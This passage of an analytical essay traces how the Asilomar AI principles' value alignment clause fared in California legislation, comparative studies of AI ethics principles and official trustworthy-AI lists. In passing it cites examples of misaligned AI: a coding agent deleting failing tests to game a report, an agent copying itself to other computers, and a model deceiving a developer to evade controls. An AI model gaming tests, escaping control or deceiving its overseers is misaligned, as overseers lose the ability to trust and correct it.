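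The comparison below helps show how far the bill built on the principles. The matches are approximate because the bill did not refer to principles by number.

| Subject of a standard under AB 459 | Closest Asilomar principle |
| --- | --- |
| Human responsibility for AI tools | 9, responsibility |
| Appeals against decisions made by AI tools | None |
| Records and monitoring of government use | None |
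| Transparency and explainability | 7 and 8, transparency |
| Reliability and robustness | 6, safety |
| Reducing misuse | 9, in part |
| Privacy of residents | 12 and 13, privacy |
| Monitoring of automation and lost jobs | 15, shared prosperity, in part |
| Monitoring of bias and discrimination | 11, human values, in part |
| Monitoring of effectiveness and accuracy | None |
| Monitoring of unforeseen consequences | 10, value alignment, at a stretch |

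An agency that monitored unforeseen consequences might notice that a system was pursuing the wrong goal, but only after the system was in use. The value alignment clause, by contrast, requires assurance in the design. Several of the other standards, such as appeals and record-keeping, would be more useful to a citizen dealing with a government office than anything on the Asilomar list.

FLI had proposed nearly the same standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 976 (Chau et al.)* (2019) quotes FLI's letter in support of the commission. FLI suggested minimum standards to foster accountability, prioritise safety and security, protect privacy, and monitor effects such as job losses and discrimination. The staff analysis of Kiley's bill said that this was "precisely what this bill does". FLI had published the value alignment clause two years earlier, and the legislature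 had already endorsed it, but FLI recommended these other standards instead.

The practical reason for this was that FLI's suggestions suited the systems California actually had. Rudy Salas, a Democrat with an AI bill of his own that year, estimated that 80% of state agencies did not use AI. The uses he listed were chatbots, automatic processing and the profiling of potential parolees. None of these is highly autonomous in the ordinary sense, so the clause as adopted would have applied to almost nothing.

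### The bill that contained the clause

The clause came closest to becoming California law in AB 594, a bill Salas introduced in February 2019. At first the bill was one sentence stating that the Legislature intended to pass legislation about AI. A month later it contained all 23 principles, but they were removed by the end of spring.

| Version of AB 594 in 2019 | Main content | Value alignment clause |
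| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | Intent to legislate on AI | Absent |
| 19 March | An advisory commission and a chief AI officer for the state | Present in full |
| 16 May | The chief AI officer | Absent |
| 30 August | An optional post, and guidelines for state agencies | Absent |

The March version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019) would have had the commission develop a policy framework for AI. Its tasks would have included establishing an ethical framework "informed by" the 23 Asilomar principles. To define those principles, the bill would have added the text of each one to the Government Code without its heading, so Principle 10 would have appeared there without the name "Value Alignment".

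Even in this form, the clause could have affected developers only indirectly. The commission would have had until January 2022 to deliver an advisory report, and the bill stated that nobody had to carry out its findings unless the Legislature passed another law. The commission would also only have had to be "informed by" the 23 principles, so it could have concentrated on whichever ones it liked.

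The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 594 (Salas)* (2019), cited ACR 215 and called the bill consistent with policies the Legislature had supported before. It reproduced eight of the principles as examples but left out the value alignment clause. The eight covered beneficial research, links with policy-makers, explanations of harm, judicial decisions, human dignity, personal data (two principles) and shared prosperity.

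That omission proves little by itself, because a random choice of eight of the 23 principles would leave out any given one about 65% of the time. But staff also left out all five of the longer-term principles, on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. A random choice would leave out the clause and all five of those only about 5% of the time. Staff probably chose principles that seemed relevant to state government and left out the clause because it did not seem relevant.

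The amendments of 16 May removed the principles from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019), most likely because the bill had included them only to define a term in the instructions for a commission. Members cut that commission, which would have cost money, in the same amendments. The cut looks hasty, because the surviving section still took its definition of AI from section 8500.1, which the amendments had deleted. That reference stayed in the bill until August.

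What remained of the bill passed 39–0 in the Senate and 79–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The enrolled text sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019), called for guidelines on "the ethical use of artificial intelligence to benefit the public good", on efficiency, on new technologies and on benefits to workers. "Ethical use" concerns the people and agencies that use AI rather than a system's own goals.

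Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the amended bill. In *AB 594 Veto Message*, Newsom (2019) wrote that legislation was "not necessary" because the Department of Technology was already evaluating AI and a Future of Work Commission was examining its effect on jobs. The Asilomar principles had been removed from the bill more than four months earlier, so the veto did not concern them.

FLI also testified in Vermont in 2021, on bill H.263. Vermont's AI law came the following year through another bill, H.410, which created a division of artificial intelligence to review systems in state government. Like the Californian bills of 2019, it dealt mainly with the government's own AI.

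### A second endorsement, and a rival list

In June 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Assembly member Josh Hoover asked the Legislature to endorse the Asilomar principles again. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called his resolution, ACR 96, "virtually identical" to Kiley's. Staff thought the principles were as relevant as in 2017, although the years since amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology.

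However, people had started to describe the principles differently. Hoover summed them up as safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. Safety, privacy and accountability have a reasonable basis in the Asilomar list, but no principle there is headed "fairness", and the summary omits value alignment. The committee's analysis mentioned research ethics, transparency and accountability, and the idea that people's well-being should come before corporate profits. These are reasonable summaries of what officials wanted from AI in 2023, but they would also have fit most lists of principles for trustworthy AI. A member who read only the summaries would not have learned that the resolution endorsed anything about a system's goals.

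The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, on the consent calendar, which is for uncontroversial measures passed without debate. The last action listed in *ACR 96*, the resolution's history on the legislative tracker Open States, is the Senate's referral of it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August 2023.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, marks the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024 in its entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*. This is almost certainly a mistake. The resolution's history shows no Senate committee or floor vote and no filing with the Secretary of State. California's two-year session ended on 30 November 2024, when unfinished measures lapsed, so a person or program probably mistook the closing date for a date of enactment. AGORA's machine-generated summary of ACR 96 does mention value alignment, unlike Hoover's.

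On the day the Senate sent ACR 96 to committee, the Secretary of State filed another resolution on AI, Senate Concurrent Resolution 17. In *SCR17*, both houses of the California Legislature backed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in 2022. The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. These principles protect people's rights, opportunities and access to services from harm by automated systems. They apply to a system's own goals only if those goals make the system unsafe or discriminatory.

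Like ACR 215, SCR 17 imposed no requirements on developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the Blueprint contained no specific policies or statutory language. The committee also disclosed that ChatGPT had generated the resolution in January 2023.

There is little evidence that the Legislature preferred the federal list of rights to the Asilomar principles. SCR 17 had a head start of more than four months, and Hoover's ACR 96 would only have repeated a position the Legislature already held. Still, the Senate did not take up ACR 96, even though it had another year to do so.

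### Rules for advanced models

In 2024 the Legislature took up the kind of system that had worried the clause's drafters. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to the largest and most expensive AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would have had to write safety plans and submit them to the state attorney general, who could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill's text as quoted by TheWrap.

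A shutdown switch is a precaution for when alignment fails. If a coding agent starts copying itself to other companies' computers, its developer can stop it with a working switch, but only if somebody notices the problem in time. The switch does not give the agent better goals. SB 1047's shutdown duty was therefore closest to the Asilomar principles on human control and on planning for catastrophic risks.

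An early version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required something like assurance. Under the spring text, a developer could determine whether its model qualified for a "positive safety determination", which it did if the developer could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. This test covered what a model could do, not what it would try to do, so the model's goals would not have affected whether it qualified.

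Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only large and expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower successor also by Wiener that relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

SB 53's definitions cover some consequences of misaligned goals, although the law does not incorporate the Asilomar principles or require developers to align a model's goals with human values. The law counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as one source of catastrophic risk. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke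 it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53's provision on deception is the closest Californian law has come to addressing value alignment. It requires developers to consider whether a model is working against them, as well as whether it has hurt anyone. But developers only have to report incidents after they happen, so a company whose models repeatedly deceived it could still comply fully by reporting each case. The clause would require developers to have good grounds for confidence in a model's alignment before anything went wrong.

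### The warning in the AB 316 analysis

ACR 215 reappeared in 2025 in the staff analysis of AB 316, a bill by Maggy Krell. Under the bill, defendants who had developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone could not argue in their defense that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) justifies this rule on the grounds that autonomous systems, especially those that learn, can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and courts may then struggle to decide who is to blame.

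The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* cites the Asilomar principles for their warning about AI's risks, not for the principle on the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems, although that principle was highly relevant. According to the analysis, one of the principles' key admonitions is to "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential".

Those words are not in the resolution. The nearest passage is Principle 21, which says that catastrophic and existential risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts" in proportion to their expected impact. The misquotation is fairly mild, since planning for such risks requires recognising them, but it leaves out the requirement to act on them. The analysis also described California as joining the "list" of endorsers, much as FLI's announcement had in 2018, so staff may have worked from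 a summary instead of the text of ACR 215.

AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, after votes of 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. It may do more for goal alignment than the resolution did, though it never mentions alignment. If a delivery robot knocks somebody down because its designers left pedestrians out of the score it optimizes, the company can no longer argue in its defense that the robot chose its route by itself. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the company can still dispute what caused the accident or whether it was foreseeable. But a company that expects to pay for its robot's choices has a financial reason to check what the robot is optimizing for.

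## Where comparative studies of AI principles placed the clause

In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalls that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing about a new set of AI principles "every other day". She recognised some of the vocabulary each time but could not tell how similar the documents were, and wanted "some kind of yardstick".

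The true pace was probably slower, but still hard to keep up with. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) collected 200 documents on AI ethics and governance, of which 61 came from 2018, more than one a week.

An official drafting AI principles in 2019 could read a comparative study in an afternoon and learn what most existing lists agreed on. The value alignment clause had its own heading on the Asilomar list, but it is much harder to find in these studies.

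### How a synthesis loses a clause

Researchers who compare AI principles usually choose the documents, mark the passages that state a principle, sort those passages under a few headings and then, in most studies, count the documents that have a passage under each heading.

A clause can disappear at any of these steps, but most easily during the sorting, because a heading keeps only what the rules under it have in common. The more unusual a rule is, the less of it survives. Suppose a hospital has three rules: lock the medicine cupboard, wash your hands, and check the patient's name before giving a drug. A consultant accurately files all three under "patient safety", but a second hospital that copies only that heading may lock its cupboards and supply soap without ever checking a name.

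Ranking headings by how many documents mention them causes a different problem, because the ranking measures agreement. A demand that appears in four lists will rank far below one that appears in 70, even if the four lists are right to include it.

### AI4People's five principles

AI4People was a European expert project that began in February 2018. Its committee wanted ethical principles to support 20 policy recommendations. The project's paper, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), combined six existing sets because the committee saw little point in writing another from scratch. The six were the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles in an IEEE report on ethical design, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI.

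The committee set aside Asilomar's five research principles, including Principle 2, the only one on the list besides the value alignment clause that mentions aligning AI with values. The remaining 18 principles, including the clause, made up more than a third of the 47 that the committee counted across all six sets.

The committee then compared the 47 principles with four from bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice. It thought the four fitted surprisingly well but did not cover understanding AI decisions and holding someone to account for them. All six documents referred to both, so the committee added a fifth principle, "explicability".

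The article's discussion of each heading mentions some Asilomar principles as examples. The table below counts a principle as mentioned if the article quotes it or names its subject. Both privacy principles are included, although it is unclear whether both meet this test.

| AI4People's heading | Asilomar principles mentioned |
| --- | --- |
| Beneficence | 23, common good |
| Non-maleficence | 12 and 13, privacy; 18, arms race; 19, capability caution; 22, self-improving AI |
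| Autonomy | 16, human control |
| Justice | 14, shared benefit; 15, shared prosperity |
| Explicability | 7 and 8, transparency |
| None | 6, safety; 9, responsibility; 10, value alignment; 11, human values; 17, non-subversion; 20, importance; 21, risks |

The article therefore omits seven of the 18 principles. A principle chosen at random had a 39% chance of being left out, so the clause's absence is no sign that the committee disliked it. The article also omits Asilomar's principle on safety.

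The delivery robot with the speed limiter counts against the committee's claim that its five principles "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles". The robot does reasonably well on all five. It brings people their parcels, which is beneficial, and breaks 3 in 100, which is tolerable. Customers choose whether to use it, it treats them all alike, and its score is a short sum that any of them could read. But it fails the value alignment clause, because its score still ignores broken glass and only the limiter holds it back.

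A defender of the five principles could reply that non-maleficence covers this. Floridi and colleagues wanted to prevent harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines" as well as from human intent, and a robot that would smash parcels without its limiter is not harmless. This is the best case for the claim, but it works only if whoever applies the principle already knows to examine the robot's score even when its behaviour is good. Unlike "do no harm", the clause makes that check explicit by naming goals separately from behaviour.

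The committee noticed that the six documents did not make clear whether the developers or the technology should do no harm, or as it put it, "Frankenstein or his monster". The clause answers this fairly clearly by giving designers a duty concerning what the system pursues. Quoting it would have helped, but the committee did not, and concluded that the point was simply to prevent harm from either source.

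Bioethics may have made the clause easier to overlook. The committee asked whether people are the patients who receive the "treatment" of AI or the doctors who prescribe it, and AI is the treatment in both cases. A drug can have bad side effects but has no goals of its own, so medical ethics never needed a principle about a treatment's goals. The committee was willing to add to the four bioethical principles when all six documents agreed, as they did on explicability but not on alignment.

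One of the article's recommendations does use the word "alignment". It calls for public participation in deciding which tasks people should not delegate to AI, "to ensure alignment with societal values". Here the word refers to whether a society's decisions about delegation match its values, not whether an AI system's goals do.

Francesca Rossi, who had called the clause the one closest to her heart, sat on the committee and is one of the article's 13 authors. It is therefore unlikely that the committee left out the clause because nobody had noticed it. Rossi may have thought that beneficence or non-maleficence covered it, or she may have raised it and lost the argument.

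### What sorting did to other Asilomar principles

Floridi and colleagues changed even the principles they did mention. Principle 19 is about forecasting. It advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The article lists it among warnings against misuse, as a need for "caution" around those limits, which sounds like advice to go slowly. Principle 23, headed "Common Good", applies only to superintelligence, but the article places it beside the House of Lords committee's call to develop AI in general for the common good, as if the two had the same scope.

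The committee placed one phrase under two headings. It used the Partnership on AI's aim that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible" as an example of beneficence, and Asilomar's Principle 14, which contains the same eight words, as an example of justice. Either choice is defensible, since spreading a benefit widely is both kind and fair. But because identical wording can go under either heading, a reader can't infer the wording from the heading. Someone who learns that the Asilomar list supports "justice" would not know that it includes a principle on widely shared benefits and, unlike the Montreal Declaration, does not mention discrimination.

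The committee warned readers about some of this, noting "subtle distinctions" in what the documents meant by justice. It was also working towards 20 recommendations, and five principles are much easier to build on than 47. The synthesis is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to what the documents themselves require.

### Eight themes from 36 documents

In 2020, Fjeld and her colleagues published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which compares 36 documents and sorts their contents into eight broad themes, each containing several narrower principles. This design should preserve more detail than five headings do.

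In Corrêa and colleagues' summary of the results, fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and transparency in 94%. Safety and security appeared in 81% and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values were the least common, at 69% each.

The promotion of human values seems the natural theme for the clause. That theme contains three narrower principles: human values and human flourishing, access to technology, and the use of AI to benefit society. The first appeared in 16 of the 36 documents (44%). The whole theme appeared in 25, so nine documents must have qualified only through access, social benefit, or both.

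The 44% is for "human values and human flourishing", a very wide category, so an official could easily misread it as showing that nearly half of all AI principles call for value alignment. A company's principles belong in the category if they express the hope that its AI will help humanity flourish, even if the company has never considered what its systems pursue. If the clause is in this category too, it counts as one document out of 16, and the number would be the same if the Asilomar drafters had deleted the words "goals" and "assured".

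Principle 16 of the Asilomar list, under which people choose how and whether to delegate decisions, did much better. Fjeld and her colleagues used it as their model statement of human control, and AI4People had quoted it in full as its Asilomar example for autonomy. Principle 16 suits a synthesis because it expresses one idea that other lists share and fits an existing heading. Including it does not cover the value alignment clause, however, since a coding agent that deletes failing tests can satisfy Principle 16.

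According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld and her colleagues warned that documents describe the same principle in varied and even opposite ways, and that this language may hide other values. Fjeld and her colleagues did not treat their percentages as proof of agreement. The value alignment clause may well be one of the hidden values.

### Alignment as a strategy for doing good

A larger study had appeared the year before. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents, including the Asilomar list. One researcher attached 3,457 short labels, or codes, to all the relevant text, and 1,180 of them concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the codes into 13 categories and merged these into 11.

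| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

Alignment is not one of the 11 categories, nor is it among the codes listed under them. The researchers drew the codes from the documents but relied on existing ethical literature for the categories. That literature has long had categories for dignity, justice and beneficence, but traditionally not for the goals of a machine.

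Jobin and colleagues mention "aligning AI with human values" once in their article, under beneficence, as one of several strategies for promoting good. They credit the idea to the IEEE and to Smart Dubai, a government body in the United Arab Emirates, but not to the Asilomar list, which has a principle headed "Value Alignment".

The missing credit for alignment looks odd but probably means little, because the citations are evidently incomplete. In describing their 11 principles, the researchers cite the Asilomar list nine times, with three citations each under privacy and non-maleficence, two under beneficence and one under transparency. They do not cite it under dignity, which Asilomar's Principle 11 names, or under responsibility, which is the heading of its Principle 9.

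The coding scheme is more revealing. It has room for nearly every part of the clause, but in different places.

| Part of the clause | Nearest place in the scheme of Jobin and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| "designed so that" | Building norms into a system, a technical route to justice |
| "goals" | "Goals/Purposes/Intentions", under impact assessment |
| "can be assured" | Tests, audits and assessments, under non-maleficence |
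| "align with human values" | A strategy for beneficence |
| "throughout their operation" | Checking a system's integrity over time, under trust |

It is unknown whether the researchers split the clause this way, and some of the matches are loose. The "goals" in their scheme, for example, could be those of a company or a government. Even together, the five places omit the requirement that connects them, which is that someone must be able to give assurance about the system's own goals. The scheme puts "Goals/Purposes/Intentions" in a separate family of themes about AI's impact, not among the ethical principles.

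Solidarity got a heading and alignment did not, more likely because solidarity was already an established ethical principle when the researchers chose their categories than because fewer documents mentioned alignment. Solidarity had only six documents, and at least four in the sample called for some kind of alignment: those from Asilomar, the IEEE and Smart Dubai, and IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Corrêa and colleagues quote the IBM guide as telling designers that AI should "align with the norms and values of your user group". A search for the idea could well turn up more documents.

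The choice of headings also affected which gaps the study could find. Jobin and colleagues warned that dignity, solidarity and sustainability were underrepresented and called for more attention to them. They could see this because each had its own row in the table, with a low number in it. Alignment had no row, so nothing in the results would have prompted anyone to ask whether too few documents mentioned it.

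A researcher can still notice such a gap by looking for what is missing, as the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff did with 21 documents. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary, he listed the lack of discussion of long-term risks, including the safety of AI with human-level general abilities, among the field's blind spots. That subject is broader than the clause, but it would have led a reader toward the clause.

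The 84 documents also included the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) and AI4People's own article, itself a synthesis, from which Jobin and colleagues coded only the 20 recommendations. Effy Vayena was an author of both the AI4People article and the larger study. The article was one document in 84, so its effect on the numbers was tiny, but anything AI4People had left out could not enter the larger study through it.

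### A heading of its own, shared with everything else

Corrêa and colleagues named alignment in the heading of one of their 17 principles, "Human-Centeredness/Alignment", which holds that AI systems should be centred on human values and aligned with them.

A team of ten began with a list of expected principles that included "Human-Centeredness" but not alignment. After each member had read a share of the documents, the team merged some principles and added others. They added a principle only if it appeared more than ten times and could not fit under an existing heading without changing its meaning. Alignment became the second half of the "Human-Centeredness" heading rather than a separate principle. One team member then classified all 200 documents, consulting the others in doubtful cases. This made the results more consistent but also more dependent on one person's judgment.

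The team admitted that this heading was weak, calling it a "catch-all". Many documents defined human-centred AI as a collection of things that people value, such as freedom, privacy and non-discrimination. A company's promise to protect privacy because its customers care about it could therefore count towards "Alignment". As a result, the heading makes alignment look more common than it is, whereas Jobin and colleagues had made it too hard to find.

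Even so, "Human-Centeredness/Alignment" was not among the seven most common principles in either the United States or the United Kingdom. The seventh most common principle appeared in 20 of the 58 documents from the United States (34.4%) and 10 of the 24 from the United Kingdom (41.6%). At most 30 of these 82 documents can therefore have included "Human-Centeredness/Alignment", and fewer, perhaps far fewer, must have called for goal alignment in particular.

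The documents under the heading also differed on whose values count. In one, people in general would determine how developers collect and use their data, so that the resulting technology benefits them. IBM's guide refers to the values of "your user group", which, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, could be small and select. Rossi's rewording of the clause has the same weakness. At a bank, for example, the user group would include loan officers but not loan applicants.

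The study also classified each document by the kind of problem that motivated it. It listed "misaligned AGI", meaning misaligned AI with general human-level abilities, among the long-term problems, which it described as hypothetical or at best uncertain. Only three documents in 200 dealt mainly with long-term problems, although about half combined them with short-term ones. The classification was reasonable for 2022 but is now outdated, since an ordinary coding agent that deletes failing tests also has a misaligned goal. The Asilomar drafters, by contrast, had put the clause under "Ethics and Values" rather than "Longer-term Issues".

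### What copied wording can prove

Sorting principles into categories hides their wording, so a reader tracing the clause from list to list has to compare the texts themselves. This comparison will usually reveal a borrowed sentence but may miss a borrowed idea.

In December 2017, UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, issued the ten principles that most clearly resemble the Asilomar list. Three of Asilomar's principles have close counterparts there: Principle 11, on compatibility with human dignity, rights and cultural diversity; Principle 14, on shared benefit; and Principle 15, on shared prosperity.

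The evidence for Principle 14 is weaker than it looks. Jobin and colleagues found the phrase "as many people as possible" in three documents: UNI's, Asilomar's and the Partnership on AI's. They date the Partnership's tenets to September 2016, four months before the Asilomar list. The Asilomar drafters probably took the phrase from the Partnership, since FLI drew on existing documents for its list. UNI could have taken it from either the Partnership or Asilomar, so the shared wording doesn't show that UNI copied Asilomar.

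"Economic prosperity" is better evidence. Jobin and colleagues credit this idea to only two of the 84 documents, UNI's and Asilomar's, in their account of what the documents meant by doing good. Their citations are incomplete, as the case of dignity shows, so other documents may also have contained it. But a shared idea is more informative when it is rare, and Asilomar's list came out almost eleven months before UNI's. Together with the similarity to Principle 11, this makes it likely that somebody at UNI consulted the Asilomar principles or another text that drew on them.

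This kind of overlap does not show whether UNI agreed with the rest of the Asilomar list, or whether any employer acted differently as a result. A comparison of wording would also miss the clause's influence on a drafter who was persuaded by it but wrote a demand for well-behaved machines in entirely different words.

If UNI did work from the full list, its drafters had the value alignment clause in front of them, directly above Principle 11, and left it out. That would be some evidence that the clause did not appeal to them, although a federation of unions had obvious reasons to care more about how employers share the gains. But the drafters may have relied on a summary or a news report. Gizmodo, for example, printed the text of Principle 11 under the name "value alignment", so a drafter who relied on its report could have copied that text believing it was the value alignment clause.

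## What official trustworthy AI lists say about an AI system's goals

Six official bodies published widely used trustworthy AI lists between 2018 and 2023. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposed five principles. The European Commission's expert group, HLEG, published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies adopted the OECD's text a month later. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, followed with its own list in 2021. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

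None of the six lists contains a requirement equivalent to the value alignment clause, though most touch on its subject. HLEG's draft contained a warning about losing value alignment, worded almost like the clause, but the group cut the passage. In the table, "behaviour only" means that a list calls for systems to act as people intended, regardless of the systems' goals.

| List | Does it mention the system's own goals? | Does it ask that they match human values or intent? | Does it consider far more capable systems? |
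| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House of Lords committee, 2018 | No | No | Yes, but only to set them aside |
| HLEG draft, 2018 | Yes | Behaviour only, with a footnote warning that alignment could fail | Yes, as a disputed concern |
| HLEG final text, 2019 | Only as something people supply | Behaviour, and "alignment with ethical norms" | In one short paragraph |
| OECD, 2019 | Only as something people define | Behaviour only, loosely | No |
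| G20, 2019 | No | Behaviour only, loosely | No |
| UNESCO, 2021 | No | No | Briefly, for their effect on how people see themselves |
| NIST, 2023 | Yes, in the definition of AI | Behaviour only | No |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Yes, in the definition of AI | Behaviour only | No |

### Whose goals the lists describe

HLEG's draft defines AI systems as systems designed by humans that, "given a complex goal", observe their surroundings, reason about them and choose the best action for reaching that goal. In a companion paper on definitions, published in April 2019, the group added that current systems receive their goals from people and do not define their own. That is true of the delivery robot, but the designer who wrote its score left out breakage, which people cared about. The word "given" covers both the goal people had and the goal they wrote down, so the definition does not distinguish between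 them.

The draft also uses the phrase "ethical purpose", which its glossary defines by what people do with a system rather than by what the system pursues. An AI system has an ethical purpose if people develop, deploy and use it in compliance with fundamental rights, regulation and core values. HLEG dropped the phrase from the final guidelines. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page gives their three components as lawful, ethical and robust AI.

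The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system was similarly limited to machine-based systems that worked towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries replaced those words with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the revised principles of May 2024 use the new definition. The OECD's explanatory memorandum says that objectives can be implicit in training data, or not fully known in advance.

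The OECD's new definition of an AI system improves on the old one because it covers implicit objectives. A coding agent that deletes failing tests, for example, pursues a clean test report, an objective that its developer never wrote down and its user doesn't want. The old definition fit this agent only on the false assumption that somebody had defined that objective. But the definition only determines which systems the OECD's principles cover, and the OECD did not add a principle about whether implicit objectives are good ones.

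NIST had already made part of this change. It adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its framework but left out "human-defined", so a system's "given set of objectives" can come from any source. The G20 adopted the OECD's principles without the definition, which contained the only mention of a system's objectives.

The Lords committee called AI "a tool which is already deeply embedded in our lives". UNESCO describes AI systems by what they can do, such as processing information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. Any aim its recommendation mentions belongs to people, who must choose an AI method proportionate to it.

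### Human values, intentions and oversight

The OECD's second AI principle, whose 2019 heading included the phrase "human-centred values", applies to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who develop or operate AI. They have to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A courier company could comply and still run a robot that ignores broken glass, so the principle does not ensure value alignment. The 2024 revision changed the heading to name those values directly, along with fairness and privacy, which makes readers less likely to confuse the principle with value alignment.

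When HLEG's draft came out, Mariya Gabriel, the European commissioner for the digital economy, wanted the use of AI to be "aligned with our core values", as quoted in The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). This standard applies to how people use AI, so a general who deploys a well-designed weapon against civilians fails it, but one who uses a weapon system for a lawful purpose, unaware that it pursues the wrong targets, arguably meets it.

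Read on its own, one sentence in HLEG's final text comes closer to the clause than anything else in the six final lists, because it says that the systems themselves should be ethical. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, quotes it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019): to be trustworthy, AI systems should also be ethical, "ensuring alignment with ethical norms". However, Smuha explains that the requirement to be lawful, ethical and robust applies to the actors and processes around a system, and that the group added a passage making trustworthiness a property of people and technology together. A bank could therefore meet the standard by having a conscientious clerk correct the output of a system with a bad goal. This is sensible for a system that a clerk supervises, but it gives no guidance for one that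 acts alone.

Robustness partly covers the same subject. In the draft, safety means that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do" without harming people, resources or the environment. The final text similarly calls for systems to reliably behave as intended. The OECD's 2019 wording, which the G20 repeated, is looser and calls only for them to "function appropriately". Someone watching a boat circle for points instead of finishing the race could see that it fails all of these standards, but the delivery robot with the speed limiter meets them.

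In one sentence of the draft, HLEG went beyond ordinary robustness and wanted systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". A system may be corrected after every attempt during training but almost never once customers have it, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. HLEG also called for more testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increases. This resembles the clause's restriction to "highly autonomous" systems, but uses a sliding scale, which is probably better than an undefined threshold. In the final text, testing should instead increase as people's ability to oversee the system falls.

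Under the draft's requirement on human autonomy, a system that helps a user must support the user's own preferences, and the user's well-being "as explicitly defined by the user" must be central to how it functions. The chatbot that praises a plan to put a user's savings into a restaurant fails this requirement if the user has said that financial security matters most. The clause doesn't cover the chatbot. But the draft's standard has the same weakness as Rossi's rewording of the clause, since the user may be a misanthrope.

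#### Power to intervene

Several lists rely on people being able to stop a system. UNESCO allows people to hand over control in limited contexts but insists that this decision remains theirs, and that as a rule they should not leave life and death decisions to AI. This is close to Asilomar's Principle 16. The OECD's 2024 revision calls for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended functionality. These powers are useful, but only after somebody has noticed a failure.

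The Lords committee suggested a code of five principles, listed in Research Live's *UK needs AI code of ethics, says Lords report*. The first three concern the common good, intelligibility and fairness, and data rights, and the fourth is a right to education. The fifth is that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us* (2018) treated this prohibition as the main recommendation, although it comes last in the code and the committee's own summary does not single it out.

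The word "vested" weakens the principle against vesting the power to deceive in AI. The principle works well when a government buys a deceptive AI system, but less well when a system deceives because doing so helps it complete an ordinary task. When Claude Mythos 5 deceived a real developer in the 2026 test, nobody had given it the authority to do so.

The Lords' report discusses whether a system understands what people want only in its section on autonomous weapons. The British government counted a military system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The committee objected that most other governments used quite different definitions, and asked for a new one within eight months. It was right to object, because the British definition would exclude a missile that selects its own targets without understanding its commander's intent, which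 is arguably more worrying than one that does understand. However, the committee was concerned with the definition's effect on international negotiations, and it did not discuss whether civilian AI systems understand intent.

#### What NIST means by "align"

NIST's framework uses the word "align" for people's decisions about AI systems rather than the systems' goals, even though it is the most technical of the six lists and the most likely to address goal alignment. NIST writes that responsible practices can help "align the decisions about AI system design, development, and uses" with intended aims and values.

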